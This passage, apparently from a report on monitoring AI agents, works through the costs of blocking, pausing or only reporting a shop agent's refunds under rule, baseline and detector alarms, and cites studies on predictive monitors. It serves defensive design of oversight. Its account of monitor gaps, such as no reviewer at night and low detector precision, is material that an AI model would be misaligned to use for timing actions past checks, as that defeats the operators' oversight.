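Most of the authorised sessions were security reviews, permission checks and similar work that looks like an attack. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had asked for the work and whether they were allowed to request it. The shop could save its reviewers time by attaching the order, the customer's request and any approval to each alarm.

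### Blocking, pausing or reporting

The shop can let each part of its monitor take a different action. Suppose a bad refund costs the shop $150 on average, refusing a good one costs $60 in lost business, and holding a refund while someone checks it costs $5. At a 2% attack rate, about 55% of the shop's rule alarms and 22% of its baseline alarms are correct. The table adds a detector with Snowflake's 3.4% for comparison.

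| Source of 100 alarms | Losses prevented | Cost of refusing every refund | Cost of checking every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | $8,250 | $2,700 | $500 |
| Baseline | $3,300 | $4,680 | $500 |
| Detector with 3.4% precision | $510 | $5,796 | $500 |

With these costs, refusing refunds is worthwhile when the rules raise the alarm but not when the baseline does. Pausing refunds for review is worthwhile for both, though only barely for the weakest detector. The calculation assumes reviewers are always right and available. If nobody is on duty at night, a pause blocks the refund until morning.

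The approval rule is a good candidate for blocking. It concerns money that the shop can't recover, it can run at the moment of payment, and a blocked agent has an obvious next step, which is to ask the manager. A wrong block therefore usually causes a delay without losing the shop a customer. This holds only if the shop records approvals reliably. Rules that raise many false alarms should only report.

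The baseline is better suited to pausing a payment or a data export, because a high score means the action is unusual and a person has to find out why. If an action is easy to undo, the baseline can just report it. A slow LLM judge may also be limited to reporting, unless the operator reserves it for a few risky actions.

The shop should be more cautious about acting on predictions. ProbGuard's early stops prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed, and Vasudev and colleagues found that even a warning can make an otherwise successful run fail. The shop should start a predictive monitor in report-only mode, measure its false-positive rate on real traffic, and then compare runs with and without the intervention.

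Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks for that comparison. This may be enough to reveal severe disruption. But if 2% of runs are bad, the pilot will contain about one, so the shop would have to add staged attacks to learn how much harm the intervention prevents.
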